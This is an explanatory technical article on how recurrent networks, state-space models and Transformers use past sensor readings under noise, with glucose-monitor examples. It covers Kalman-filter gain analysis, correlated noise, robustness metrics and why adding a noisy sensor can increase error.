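# Sequence models and noisy sensors: when memory of past readings helps and when it hurts

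## How sequence models use past readings, and what sensor noise is

A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor that people with diabetes wear on the skin to estimate their blood sugar, typically every five minutes. A program that warns of dangerous lows can use only the latest reading or all the readings from the last half hour. Suppose the readings have hovered around 100 mg/dL and the newest one is 80. If the wearer rolled over in bed and squeezed the sensor, the new reading is wrong and the earlier ones are a better guide to the wearer's blood sugar. If the wearer took too much insulin, the fall is real, and a program that averages the new reading with six older ones will raise the alarm late.

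A sequence model reads data in order and can use what came earlier. Memory here means any use of readings earlier than the current one. It helps when the errors in past readings cancel out, and hurts when an old error lingers or the past no longer resembles the present. Adding sensors can also help or hurt. A second glucose monitor adds information, but if it is far less reliable than the first, a plain average of the two can be worse than the first alone. A designer therefore has to decide how much of the past to use and how many sensors to use.

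### Models with and without memory

A memoryless model computes each output from the current reading only, yₜ = f(xₜ). A bad reading therefore affects only one output, but the model cannot reduce noise by averaging over several readings.

The simplest way to add memory is to give an ordinary model a window, which is a fixed-length stretch of recent readings. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* with gradient-boosted trees, which are large collections of small decision trees. To estimate heart rate from a wrist device, they flattened 512 time steps of six sensor channels into one list of numbers. These trees have no internal state, but they use memory in the sense meant here because their input includes past readings.

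A recurrent network instead carries a hidden state, a vector of numbers that summarises what the network has read so far. The plain version updates this state by hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁), where W and U are learned weights and tanh squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. Training traces each error back through the steps that led to it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) that this error signal tends to grow or shrink exponentially with the number of steps. If it shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, about half a percent remains after fifty steps, and the network hardly learns that a reading from so long ago mattered.

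Their remedy was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It keeps a separate memory cell whose content passes from one step to the next unchanged unless something is added, and learned gates control what gets in and out. The 1997 version had no way to clear the cell. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins pointed out that on a continual stream, with no marked end at which to reset, the state may grow indefinitely until the network breaks down. A sensor feed is just such a stream. They added a forget gate, and the standard LSTM now looks like this, where σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the numbered W, U and b are learned:

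| Part | Equation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) | Sets how much new content enters the cell |
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) | Sets how much old content stays (1 keeps all, 0 erases all) |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) | Sets how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network |
| New content | c̃ₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) | Combines the reading with the previous hidden state |
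| Cell | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ | Adds the admitted new content to the retained old content |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | Passes the visible part of the cell onward |

The cell equation shows that a bad reading can linger, because whatever it adds to the cell is multiplied by fₜ at each later step. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, about half the direct contribution is left after seven steps; at 0.99, that takes about seventy. The current reading also enters all three gate equations, so an extreme value can push the forget gate towards zero and erase a good memory. It can also close the input gate, which keeps the bad reading out of the cell, if training produced weights that respond to extreme values in that way.

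In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) measured how much each part of the network matters by changing one component at a time. They ran 5,400 training experiments on speech, handwriting and music. None of their eight variants significantly improved on the standard design. The forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell were the most critical parts.

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a lighter relative, the gated recurrent unit or GRU. It has no separate cell and only two gates:

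- Update gate: zₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁)
- Reset gate: rₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁)
- Candidate: h̃ₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁))
- Hidden state: hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

The update gate sets the balance between the old state and the new candidate, so a GRU cannot add more of the candidate without keeping less of the old state. An LSTM can, because it controls the two amounts separately. When the reset gate is near zero, the candidate depends on the current reading alone. These equations follow Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*. In the paper that introduced the GRU, zₜ multiplies the old state instead, so a value of 0.9 there keeps most of the old state rather than replacing most of it. Chung and colleagues found that both gated designs did clearly better than the plain recurrent network on raw speech signals,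 and that all three performed similarly on music. They could not determine whether the LSTM or the GRU was better.

Linear recurrent models drop the tanh from the update, leaving hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, and put the nonlinear layers between the recurrent ones. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) found that removing the tanh raised accuracy from 43.9% to 50.4% on ListOps, one of a set of tests of long-range reasoning. The linear update also lets a computer process all time steps in parallel during training. State-space models use the same linear form but derive A and B from an equation in continuous time, sampled at regular intervals.

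In the basic versions of both, A and B stay fixed once training ends, so within the recurrence a spike fades no faster than a good reading. *Mamba* (2023) lifted that restriction by letting the update depend on the input, so that the model can pass over some inputs and retain others. *A Survey on Visual Mamba* (2024) writes out the simplest case:

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

This is a running average with an adjustable weight. The weight g on the new reading is called the gain, and a low gain means a long memory. With g fixed at 0.1, a spike of 20 units moves the estimate by only 2 units, but a real, lasting jump of 20 units moves it by only 13 after ten readings. The Kalman filter, the optimal linear rule when the dynamics and noise levels are known, computes this weight instead of learning it. *Mamba-3* (2026) adds a more powerful recurrence and complex-valued state transitions to state-space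 models, but the improvements it reports are in language modelling, not in reading sensors.

*When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) uses Transformer control policies that keep the last L observations in a buffer. The network compares these observations with one another, a step called attention, then gives each a learned weight and combines them into one summary. Every reading in the window is linked directly to every other, so the training signal does not have to pass through a long chain of steps that could weaken it. However, Orvieto and colleagues note that the computation grows with the square of L. A reading can also have full influence at age L − 1 and none at age L, whereas in a recurrent state its influence fades gradually.

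### Kinds of sensor error

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a sensor's error as the measured value minus the true value. It separates systematic errors, which are reproducible and which calibration can in principle remove, from random errors. A precise sensor gives nearly the same reading each time it measures the same value, but those readings can all be wrong.

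The table shows six ways of corrupting the same six true glucose values, which rise steadily from 100 to 110. The last column gives the plain average of the six readings, which is a crude way to use memory.

| Error | Six readings in order | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 110 | 105 |
| White noise | 101, 99, 105, 108, 106, 111 | 105 |
| Isolated spike | 100, 102, 104, 146, 108, 110 | 111.7 |
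| Constant bias | 110, 112, 114, 116, 118, 120 | 115 |
| Slow drift | 100, 104, 108, 112, 116, 120 | 110 |
| Sensor dropout | 100, 102, 0, 0, 0, 110 | 52 |
| Stale readings | 100, 102, 102, 102, 102, 110 | 103 |

White noise has no correlation from one moment to the next, so errors above and below the truth tend to cancel when readings are averaged. They cancel exactly here only because the numbers were chosen that way. Averaging reduces the effect of a spike without removing it, and the median, at 106, is more accurate. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias, because every reading is wrong by the same 10 units. Drift is worse, because a sensor that drifts upward by 2 units per reading while glucose rises by 2 gives the same readings as a healthy sensor while glucose rises by 4. The two cases can't be told apart from that signal alone. Bias and drift are both correlated noise, meaning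 each error resembles the ones just before it.

In the error-free row, the average is 105 while the current value is 110, so a program that relied on the average would be 5 units behind even with a perfect sensor.

Dropout and stale readings both involve missing information, but they look different in the data. *Tureis* (2026), a work on faulty sensors in smart homes, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running and reporting wrong data. A sensor stuck at one value can stay well inside its normal range, as the repeated 102s do. Zeros from dropout can also be hard to spot, because engineers usually rescale each channel to an average of zero before feeding it to a network, so a zero looks like an average reading instead of missing data. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues therefore give their networks an extra yes-or-no signal for each sensor that marks which zeros are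 real readings.

Sensor failures also tend to last for several steps and to affect several sensors at once. In the simulation, each sensor has one probability of failing at each step and another of recovering, and sensors that share a power line or data link also fail together. For example, with a 1% chance of failure and a 10% chance of recovery, a single sensor works 91% of the time, but each outage lasts ten steps on average, so a window of six readings can contain nothing from that sensor.

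Gammelli and colleagues note that engineers commonly assume random errors with zero mean and a symmetric distribution with a single peak. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but it fits little else in the table besides the white-noise row.

### Noise in training and noise in use

A model trained on noisy readings can adapt to the noise, for instance by learning a lower gain, which gives each new reading less weight. Training on clean data doesn't encourage this, so the model's gates may give every new reading full weight, which was right for the training data.

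Amini, Liu and Motee (2021), in *Robust Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks in Presence of Exogenous Noise*, analysed what happens when noise reaches a recurrent network whose weights are already fixed. For the plain network, with recurrent weights A, input weights B and output weights C, and noise that is independent from step to step, they proved that the expected squared change in the output eventually stays below

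‖B‖²‖C‖² × (total noise variance) / (1 − ‖A‖²)

provided ‖A‖, the most by which A can stretch the hidden state in one step, is less than 1. The denominator is where memory comes in. At ‖A‖ = 0.5 past noise can multiply the effect of the current noise by at most 1.3; at 0.9 the factor is 5.3, and at 0.99 it is about 50. This is a ceiling and a loose one, as the authors say themselves, and they argue that forcing ‖A‖ to be small can make a network less robust in practice. It also describes only noise passing through fixed weights, and leaves out the benefit of averaging.

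Training on corrupted data helps most when it matches the corruption that occurs in use. Brandt and colleagues trained a Transformer with whole sensor channels hidden at random. When they replaced a failed channel with its average value, which is almost the same corruption as in training, the error rose by about 3% on average. Without that replacement, the error rose by 48% across ten kinds of failure, compared with 72% for the same Transformer trained without hidden channels. Training with hidden channels also made the network less accurate on clean data.

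For this reason, a test that uses the same faults for training and scoring can overstate a model's robustness. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) score every model on eight faults, including drift, spikes, stuck sensors and missing data, and reserve seven related but different faults for methods that train on faults. They also select each model by its accuracy on clean data alone, as an engineer would have to do without knowing which faults will occur.

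### Measuring robustness

The obvious measure is absolute error under noise, often the root mean squared error: square each error, average, take the root. The other common measure is relative degradation, the rise in a model's error as a percentage of its own error on clean data. They can disagree badly. Take two invented models:

| | Clean error | Error under noise | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
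| Model A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 300% |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B in both conditions, so it is the better choice even though B looks fifteen times as robust. B's accuracy drops little because it was low to begin with. A model that always gave the same answer, whatever its sensors read, would show no degradation.

This happens with real models too. In the heart-rate test of Brandt and colleagues, ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the largest relative degradation of the nine models but also the lowest error under faults. Its error rose from about 2.4 beats per minute on clean data to about 5.3 with faulty sensors, while that of PatchTSMixer, which had the smallest degradation, rose from about 9.3 to 10.3. But the model with the lowest error on clean data doesn't always have the lowest error under faults. On wind-turbine data, Windmann and colleagues found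 that two models had slightly lower errors than a GRU when the sensors worked, but the GRU had the lowest error when they failed.

Relative degradation is still useful for showing how much of a model's accuracy depends on healthy sensors, but the result depends on which error measure is used. Windmann and colleagues divide mean squared errors, while Brandt and colleagues divide root mean squared errors. If the errors in the table above are root mean squared errors, Model A's error grows fourfold by Brandt's method and sixteenfold by Windmann's, so percentages from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

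An average over many faults can also hide a collapse under one of them, so Windmann and colleagues report each model's worst fault. Brandt and colleagues increase the severity of each fault in steps and record the first level at which any fault on any single sensor makes the model no better than always guessing the training average. On heart rate, PatchTSMixer, with its 10% degradation, reached that point at the mildest severity they tested, while ModernTCN reached it nearly halfway up the scale.

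## What filtering theory says about memory

For one simple kind of signal, the best use of past readings has an exact answer. Suppose the true quantity x follows a random walk: at each step it moves up or down by a random amount w with mean zero and variance q. (Variance is the average squared deviation.) A sensor adds white noise v of variance r:

- True quantity: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ
- Reading: yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

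A memoryless model's best estimate is the reading itself, so its error variance is r. The Kalman filter achieves a lower error variance by alternating two steps.

It first predicts. A random walk is as likely to go up as down, so the best forecast of the new value is the previous estimate. Call the variance of this forecast's error P. The filter then corrects, moving the forecast towards the new reading by a fraction K of the gap between them:

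new estimate = forecast + K × (reading − forecast)

The update multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − K and adds a fraction K of the sensor noise. These two errors are independent, so the new error variance is (1 − K)²P + K²r. It is smallest when the gain is K = P/(P + r), which makes it equal to Kr. The quantity takes another step before the next reading, adding q to the variance, so the next P is Kr + q. *Local Level Model* (Koopman, 2016), a set of lecture slides, derives the same updates from the properties of the normal distribution.

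After enough readings P stops changing. Setting P = Pr/(P + r) + q and multiplying out gives P² − qP − qr = 0, whose positive solution is

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

With r = 1, three speeds of movement give very different filters:

| Step variance q | P | Gain K | Error variance with memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1 |
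| 100 | 100.99 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1 |

Memory helps most when the quantity changes little between readings compared with the noise. It removes nine tenths of the error variance in the first row and about one hundredth in the last. The fraction removed depends only on the ratio of q to r. If a glucose sensor has a typical error of 10 mg/dL and glucose typically moves by 1 mg/dL between readings, the ratio is 0.01 and the filter cuts the typical error from 10 mg/dL to about 3. If glucose typically moves by 10 mg/dL, the error falls only to about 8.

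A reading that is j steps old has weight K(1 − K)ʲ in the current estimate. Forecasters call this rule simple exponential smoothing. The Kalman filter, however, starts with a higher gain, which falls towards the steady value as readings arrive. With q = 0.01 and no prior knowledge, its first four gains are 1, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, and the tenth is 0.13. A recurrent unit with its gain fixed at the steady value of 0.095 takes much longer to recover from a poor initial guess.

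### The cost of a wrong gain

The calculation needs q and r, and an engineer seldom knows either exactly. Luckily the expression (1 − K)²P + K²r gives the error for any gain, not just the best one. Gammelli and colleagues use its matrix version in their Kalman algorithm because it is numerically stable. Write V for the long-run error variance of a filter with a fixed gain. Then P = V + q, and solving for V gives

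V = [(1 − K)²q + K²r] / [1 − (1 − K)²]

The q term is the error from lagging behind the true value, and the r term is the sensor noise that gets through. For the filter tuned to q = 0.01, with K ≈ 0.095, V ≈ 4.52q + 0.05r. When the true q is 0.01, lag and noise contribute about equally, and the total is 0.095. If q rises to 1, the error variance becomes about 4.6, nearly all of it from lag. The raw reading's error variance is still 1, so the model would do far better with no memory.

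The break-even point comes much sooner, at q = 2Kr/(1 − K), or about 0.21 here. By then, the typical step has grown from 0.1 to 0.46.

The opposite mistake does less harm. A filter tuned for q = 1, with K ≈ 0.62, has an error variance of 0.45 when q is really 0.01. That is almost five times the best achievable, but less than half that of the raw reading. In this model, too high a gain never gives a larger error variance than using no memory, while too low a gain can make it arbitrarily large. A designer who is unsure how fast the quantity will move therefore has a reason to prefer the shorter memory.

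The formulas for P and K don't involve the readings, so the filter's computed error variance is still 0.095 after q has risen to 1. An engineer can find out that the gain is wrong by monitoring the gaps between readings and forecasts. The variance of these gaps should be P + r, about 1.1, but after the change it is about 6.6. Successive gaps also tend to have the same sign, because the estimate keeps trailing behind the true value.

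### One bad reading

Now suppose the filter is well tuned and a single reading has an extra error B. The table shows how much error this reading alone adds to the estimate.

| Readings since the bad one | No memory | K ≈ 0.62 | K ≈ 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0.62B | 0.095B |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24B | 0.086B |
| 7 | 0 | 0.0007B | 0.047B |
| 14 | 0 | below 0.00001B | 0.023B |

With the long memory, the error starts at 0.095B and halves about every seven steps. If someone rolls onto their glucose monitor and one reading comes out 40 mg/dL too low, a memoryless program is off by 40 for that reading only, while the filter is off by about 4 at first and still by about 2 after 35 minutes.

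Over time, the errors add up to exactly B in every column, because the weights K(1 − K)ʲ sum to one. The filter spreads the error out without reducing its total. It does reduce the sum of squared errors, from B² without memory to 0.05B² with K ≈ 0.095. The filter is therefore much better for an alarm that goes off below a threshold, where the harm comes from one large error. For a pump that doses in proportion to the estimate, the total excess or shortfall is the same with or without the filter.

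All this holds because the filter is linear. A trained network may respond to a bad reading out of proportion to its size, and the effect may last for more or less time than any fixed gain would imply.

When a sensor occasionally makes large errors, a nonlinear rule can also beat the Kalman filter. Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive KalmanNet*, note that the filter is the best estimator when the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), but only the best linear one when it is not. For example, a sensor that is exactly right 99 times in 100 and otherwise off by 10 in either direction has a noise variance of 1, so with q = 0.01 the Kalman filter's gain and error variance are both 0.095, as before. A rule that accepts every reading except those more than 5 away from the last estimate has an error variance of about 0.0001.

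### Errors that averaging does not remove

The calculations so far assumed white noise with mean zero. If every reading contains the same bias b, the average of n readings has an expected squared error of b² + r/n. With b = 0.5 and r = 1, this error is 1.25 for one reading and 0.26 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.25. The Kalman filter does no better, because its weights sum to one, so its estimate keeps the whole bias. Only outside information, such as a finger-prick blood test, can reveal the bias.

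Correlated noise lies between white noise and bias. In the simplest model, a first-order autoregressive process, errors j steps apart have correlation φʲ. With φ = 0.9, neighbouring errors correlate at 0.9 and errors ten steps apart still at 0.35. The variance of a plain average of n such readings is

(r/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/n) φʲ], summed over j from 1 to n − 1

As the average covers more readings, the bracket approaches (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 19 when φ = 0.9. The table gives the variance of the average when the quantity is constant and r = 1.

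| Readings averaged | White noise | Autocorrelation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.019 |

Averaging a hundred correlated readings thus reduces the variance about as much as averaging six independent ones. Using the best linear weights instead of equal ones lowers the variance only from 0.17 to 0.16.

The filter tuned to q = 0.01 has the same problem. If the sensor noise has an autocorrelation of 0.9 instead of zero, the filter's error variance rises from 0.095 to about 0.53. Its estimate is still more accurate than the raw reading, but its formulas still give 0.095, so a system that relies on that figure will be badly overconfident. Noise shared between sensors similarly limits how much averaging across them reduces error.

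### Gates as time scales

Once its gain has settled, the Kalman filter for a random walk is a linear recurrent network with a single unit. LSTMs and GRUs replace the fixed gain with gates that change from step to step.

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, arrived at such gates by an argument in which noise plays no part. They asked what a network needs if it is to handle the same data played at a different speed. Slowing the data down by a constant factor turns the plain recurrent network into a "leaky" one:

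hₜ₊₁ = α tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ + b) + (1 − α)hₜ

Here α is the speed, and the network retains information for roughly 1/α steps. If the speed varies, a gate gₜ, which the network computes from its inputs, has to replace the constant α. In an LSTM, gₜ corresponds to the input gate and 1 − gₜ to the forget gate. A gain of 0.095 corresponds to a forgetting time of about ten readings.

The two arguments lead to the same equation but not always to the same memory length. Suppose a monitor that reported every five minutes now reports every minute. If it repeats each value five times, the forgetting time should grow from about 10 readings to about 50, which is the same length in minutes. But if each report has independent noise, then under filtering theory the step variance per reading falls from 0.01 to 0.002, the best gain falls to 0.044, and the forgetting time is about 23 readings. The memory should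 get shorter in minutes because each minute now brings more information.

Tallec and Ollivier used their argument to derive a rule for setting the initial gate biases. Engineers often start the forget gate with a bias of 1 or 2, which gives forgetting times of only about 4 or 8 steps. If the data may contain dependencies up to T steps long, Tallec and Ollivier proposed drawing each unit's initial forget gate bias from log(u), with u uniform between 1 and T − 1, and giving the input gate the negative of that bias. Different units then start with different forgetting times. On artificial tasks that require copying symbols after a long delay, this initialization did far better than the standard one, except on an easier version that both handled well. When short-term dependencies dominated, it helped slightly or not at all.

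These are only starting values. The authors advise against holding the gates near them, because an abrupt change of time scale can be useful after a rare event. A fixed-gain filter cannot make such a change. When q rises from 0.01 to 1, a gated network can in principle respond to the large gaps by opening its gates, if training rewarded doing so.

### Storing a fact despite noise

A running average suits a quantity that varies continuously, but sometimes a model has to remember a fact, such as that the wearer took insulin two hours ago. With a gain of 0.095, a reading loses more than 99.9% of its initial influence within 75 steps. Raising the retention to 1 would preserve the fact, but all later noise would accumulate on top of it.

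Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied what it takes to store a fact for any length of time, resist noise, and learn to do so from examples. Their simplest case is one neuron that feeds back into itself:

aₜ = w tanh(aₜ₋₁) + hₜ

If the weight w is above 1, the neuron has two stable resting points, one positive and one negative, so it can store a yes or a no. A strong enough input flips it from one to the other, but inputs below a certain size never do, however long they last.

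The trouble is in the training. At a resting point, each step multiplies a small disturbance by a factor below 1, and this is why the memory withstands noise. The training signal passes back through the same factors, so it shrinks just as fast. Two weights show the conflict:

| Weight w | Largest input it always withstands | Factor per step | Training signal left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
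| 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.00000002 |

The more robust memory leaves almost no signal for learning what should have set it. Bengio and colleagues proved that this happens in any system that stores information with this kind of attractor, called hyperbolic, and stays in the region where disturbances shrink. Outside that region, small disturbances can grow and push the system into the wrong state.

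They also trained the single neuron. It received three adjustable inputs followed by random noise, and had to end near 0.8 or −0.8 depending on the class of the sequence. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial weight was small, and success became very rare as the sequences grew longer. Simulated annealing, a random search that needs no gradients, did well on this and two harder tasks but took at least ten times as much training. They concluded that gradient descent becomes less efficient as the span grows, not that it must fail.

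The LSTM gets around the theorem because its cell doesn't have to be an attractor. When the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the cell keeps its value, the input gate blocks noise, and the gradient along the cell is multiplied by 1 at each step. The difficulty is that the gates must learn when to open and close from noisy readings.

Later work has also questioned how much the 1994 account explains. *Revisiting the problem of learning long term dependencies* trained more than 40,000 recurrent networks and found evidence against the common belief that vanishing or exploding gradients make networks learn long-term links poorly. It also found that hyperbolic attractors do not fully describe what the networks learn. The conflict in the table holds mathematically for one way of storing information, but trained networks may use others.

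### Linear memory for hidden states

Under partial observability, the current reading does not reveal everything that matters for a decision, so the controller has to infer the rest from its history. A standard model is the hidden Markov model, in which a system is in one of a finite number of states, moves between them with fixed probabilities, and produces readings whose probabilities depend on the state. The ideal memory is the belief state, a list of each state's probability given all readings so far.

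Updating the belief state is not a linear operation. If s holds a score for each state (the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant), the exact update is

sₖ = log(T exp(sₖ₋₁)) + log ℓₖ

where T contains the transition probabilities and ℓₖ the probability of the new reading in each state. The first term is the obstacle. To find the probability of a state, one has to add up the probabilities of all the routes into it, and the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. Yet linear recurrent networks often do well as memories in partially observable tasks.

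Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. If each state always leads to one particular next state, and no two states lead to the same one, there is only one route into each state and nothing to add up. The transition merely reshuffles the scores, which a matrix Π can do, and the update becomes linear:

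sₖ = Πsₖ₋₁ + log ℓₖ

If a valve switches between open and closed at every step and its sensor is right 90% of the time, each reading multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of one state. Three readings that agree, after allowing for the switching, give odds of 729 to 1. The linear memory reproduces the belief state exactly. Zhao and colleagues extend the result to deterministic systems in which several states can lead to the same next state, but the input function must then also take a few recent readings and the current step number.

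Now let the valve fail to switch once in a while, with probability ε. After a hundred regular steps, the summed evidence favours one pattern so strongly that, after a missed switch, it takes roughly a hundred more readings to overturn it. The remedy is to discount the past:

sₖ = (1 − δ)Πsₖ₋₁ + δ log ℓₖ

The number δ acts as a gain. A smaller δ averages out more noise but registers an irregular move more slowly. Zhao and colleagues proved that the chance of picking the wrong state goes to zero as ε goes to zero, provided that δ also goes to zero but more slowly than ε. The memory must therefore get longer but stay short compared with the time between irregular moves. If δ is a small enough constant divided by log(1/ε), the error shrinks in proportion to ε log(1/ε), the same rate as for the exact nonlinear filter.

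They simulated the two-state example 20,000 times for each of 23 values of ε. Under their better rule, δ = 0.7/log(1/ε), the error fell towards zero as ε shrank. At ε = 0.01, irregular moves occur about once every hundred steps, and this rule gives a memory of about seven readings. With δ = ε², the memory was far too long to follow the irregular moves, and the error did not vanish. The error did not vanish with δ = 1 either, because a model with no memory is wrong whenever the sensor is wrong.

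The theorem for rare irregular moves rests on several assumptions:

- The system has finitely many states and is nearly deterministic.
- Every state that the regular pattern keeps returning to can produce every possible reading, so no single reading rules a state out.
- Any two such states differ in their reading probabilities, either at once or at some later point along their regular paths.
- The filter starts from finite scores for these states and excludes the others.
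- The designer knows the regular pattern and the reading probabilities, and sets δ to suit ε.

A version for controlled systems, in which the reshuffling depends on the action taken, requires every state to have its own distribution of readings.

Far from this regime, memory may not help at all. At ε = 0.5, the valve's next position is equally likely to be either one, whatever its current position, so the exact filter uses only the current reading. For the random walk with q = 100, the best gain was 0.99, which means the filter relied almost entirely on the current reading.

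### Why a trained network may fall short of the ideal filter

The Kalman filter is optimal only when it is given the right equations. *Stability of Jordan Recurrent Neural Network Estimator* (2025) lists the conditions as a linear system and white Gaussian noise with zero mean and known covariance. A neural network is given examples instead of equations, and training searches for weights that produce a low error on them.

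*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) identifies conditions under which a two-layer linear model, trained only to fit a single sequence, learns to approximate the Kalman filter. Its hidden layer then holds the filter's state estimates in different coordinates. The result covers linear models of linear systems, and the paper leaves recurrent and deeper networks to future work.

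Larger networks come close to the filter's accuracy but don't match it. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) compared a Transformer and a state-space model with a Kalman filter on randomly generated linear systems. The filter used the exact equations of each system and made the smallest errors. The two networks did not have these equations, but their errors stabilized after a short run of readings.

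Training may not find the right memory even when it exists. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a small game in which a player moves around a ring of twelve positions and receives only noisy signals from four beacons. A hand-built linear filter with twelve numbers in its state supported a strong policy. A standard linear recurrent layer, trained from scratch along with the policy, did worse even with 256 numbers. Since twelve numbers were enough in theory, the shortfall came from learning rather than too small a state.

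A trained network can also keep using a gain that no longer fits. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) describes KalmanNet, which retains the predict-and-correct structure of the Kalman filter but computes the gain with a recurrent network of three GRUs. It therefore doesn't need the noise levels as input. But *Adaptive KalmanNet* (2023) points out that engineers typically train it for one particular system, and that it cannot use new estimates of the noise levels while running. *Adaptive KalmanNet* gives the network one extra input, the approximate ratio of process noise to sensor noise. For the random walk, this ratio is q/r, and the best gain depends only on it.

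*Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) handles abrupt changes by adding a second network that detects when KalmanNet's error has become large. The detection signal is then used to adjust how fast KalmanNet relearns. This automates the check on the gaps between readings and forecasts.

A learned gain can still work well under some conditions that differ from its training. A French paper also titled *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) tested a related network with sensor noise different from that in training, and its accuracy stayed close to that of the optimal Kalman filter. The gain also adapted to regime changes that were absent from the training data. However, the network's estimates of its own error did not always match its actual errors.

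## Why adding a noisy sensor can increase the error

Suppose someone wears two glucose monitors, and both are right on average. Choose units in which the first monitor has an error variance of 1, and let the second have an independent error of variance s. A program that averages the two readings halves each error, which divides each variance by four, so the average has an error variance of

(1 + s) / 4

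When s exceeds 3, the average's error variance is more than 1, and the program would do better to ignore the second monitor. This happens even if the second monitor's typical error is only 1.8 times that of the first. If it is three times as large, s is 9 and the average has an error variance of 2.5.

The program can weight the readings unequally. With weight w on the second reading and 1 − w on the first, the error variance is (1 − w)² + w²s. *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index* (2026) goes through the minimisation step by step. Setting the derivative to zero gives each reading a weight proportional to one over its variance. With s = 9, this inverse-variance weighting puts 0.9 on the first reading and 0.1 on the second, for an error variance of 0.9. Adding the poor monitor therefore reduces the error variance by only a tenth compared with using the first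 reading alone, while an equal average makes it two and a half times as large.

The Kalman filter uses the same rule, with its own forecast as the other sensor. Its gain, P/(P + r), is the inverse-variance weight on a new reading, where P is the variance of the forecast and r is the variance of the reading. Gammelli and colleagues derive the general version by multiplying two bell curves. The inverse variances add, and the new mean is the average of the two means, weighted by their inverse variances.

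If the program weights all monitors equally, adding enough poor monitors will make the average more accurate than the good monitor alone. When all the errors are independent and each poor monitor has an error variance of 9, the equal average of the good monitor and n poor ones has an error variance of (1 + 9n)/(n + 1)².

| Poor monitors added | Equal average | Inverse-variance weighting |
|---|---|---|
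| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

At least seven poor monitors must be averaged with the good one to match the accuracy of the good one alone. *Bayesian Consensus* (2020) shows that, in general, an equal average of n noisy and m clean readings is at least as accurate as the clean ones alone if the noisy variance is at most (n/m + 2) times the clean variance. This assumes that the noisy instruments are correctly calibrated. If all seven poor monitors read 10 mg/dL too high, the average of the eight is 8.75 mg/dL too high, and adding more poor monitors brings the bias closer to 10.

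### When an extra sensor cannot hurt

With known noise and the best possible weights, an extra sensor never increases the expected squared error, because the program can always ignore the sensor by giving it a weight of zero.

Information theory extends this to any kind of input. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) proves that adding inputs cannot increase the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the answer once the inputs are known. But the proof concerns the information available in the inputs, which a trained model may use badly. The same paper found that a model can be less confident when it combines inputs than when it uses only one, and that wrong answers frequently come with such a drop. In *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026), adding sensor data to text lowered a truck-fault classifier's accuracy from 65.3% to 64.4%.

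Sameni (2023), in *Notes on Information Propagation in Noisy Multichannel Data Models*, worked out the theory for sensors that measure several quantities at once. The readings are x = As + v, where s lists the unknown quantities, A describes how strongly each sensor responds to each of them, and v is noise with covariance matrix Σ. Everything then depends on the signal-to-noise matrix

AᵀΣ⁻¹A

For a single sensor that measures a single quantity directly, the information matrix is one over the noise variance. In general, its inverse gives the error variances and covariances of the best weighted estimate. If two groups of sensors have independent noise, their information matrices add.

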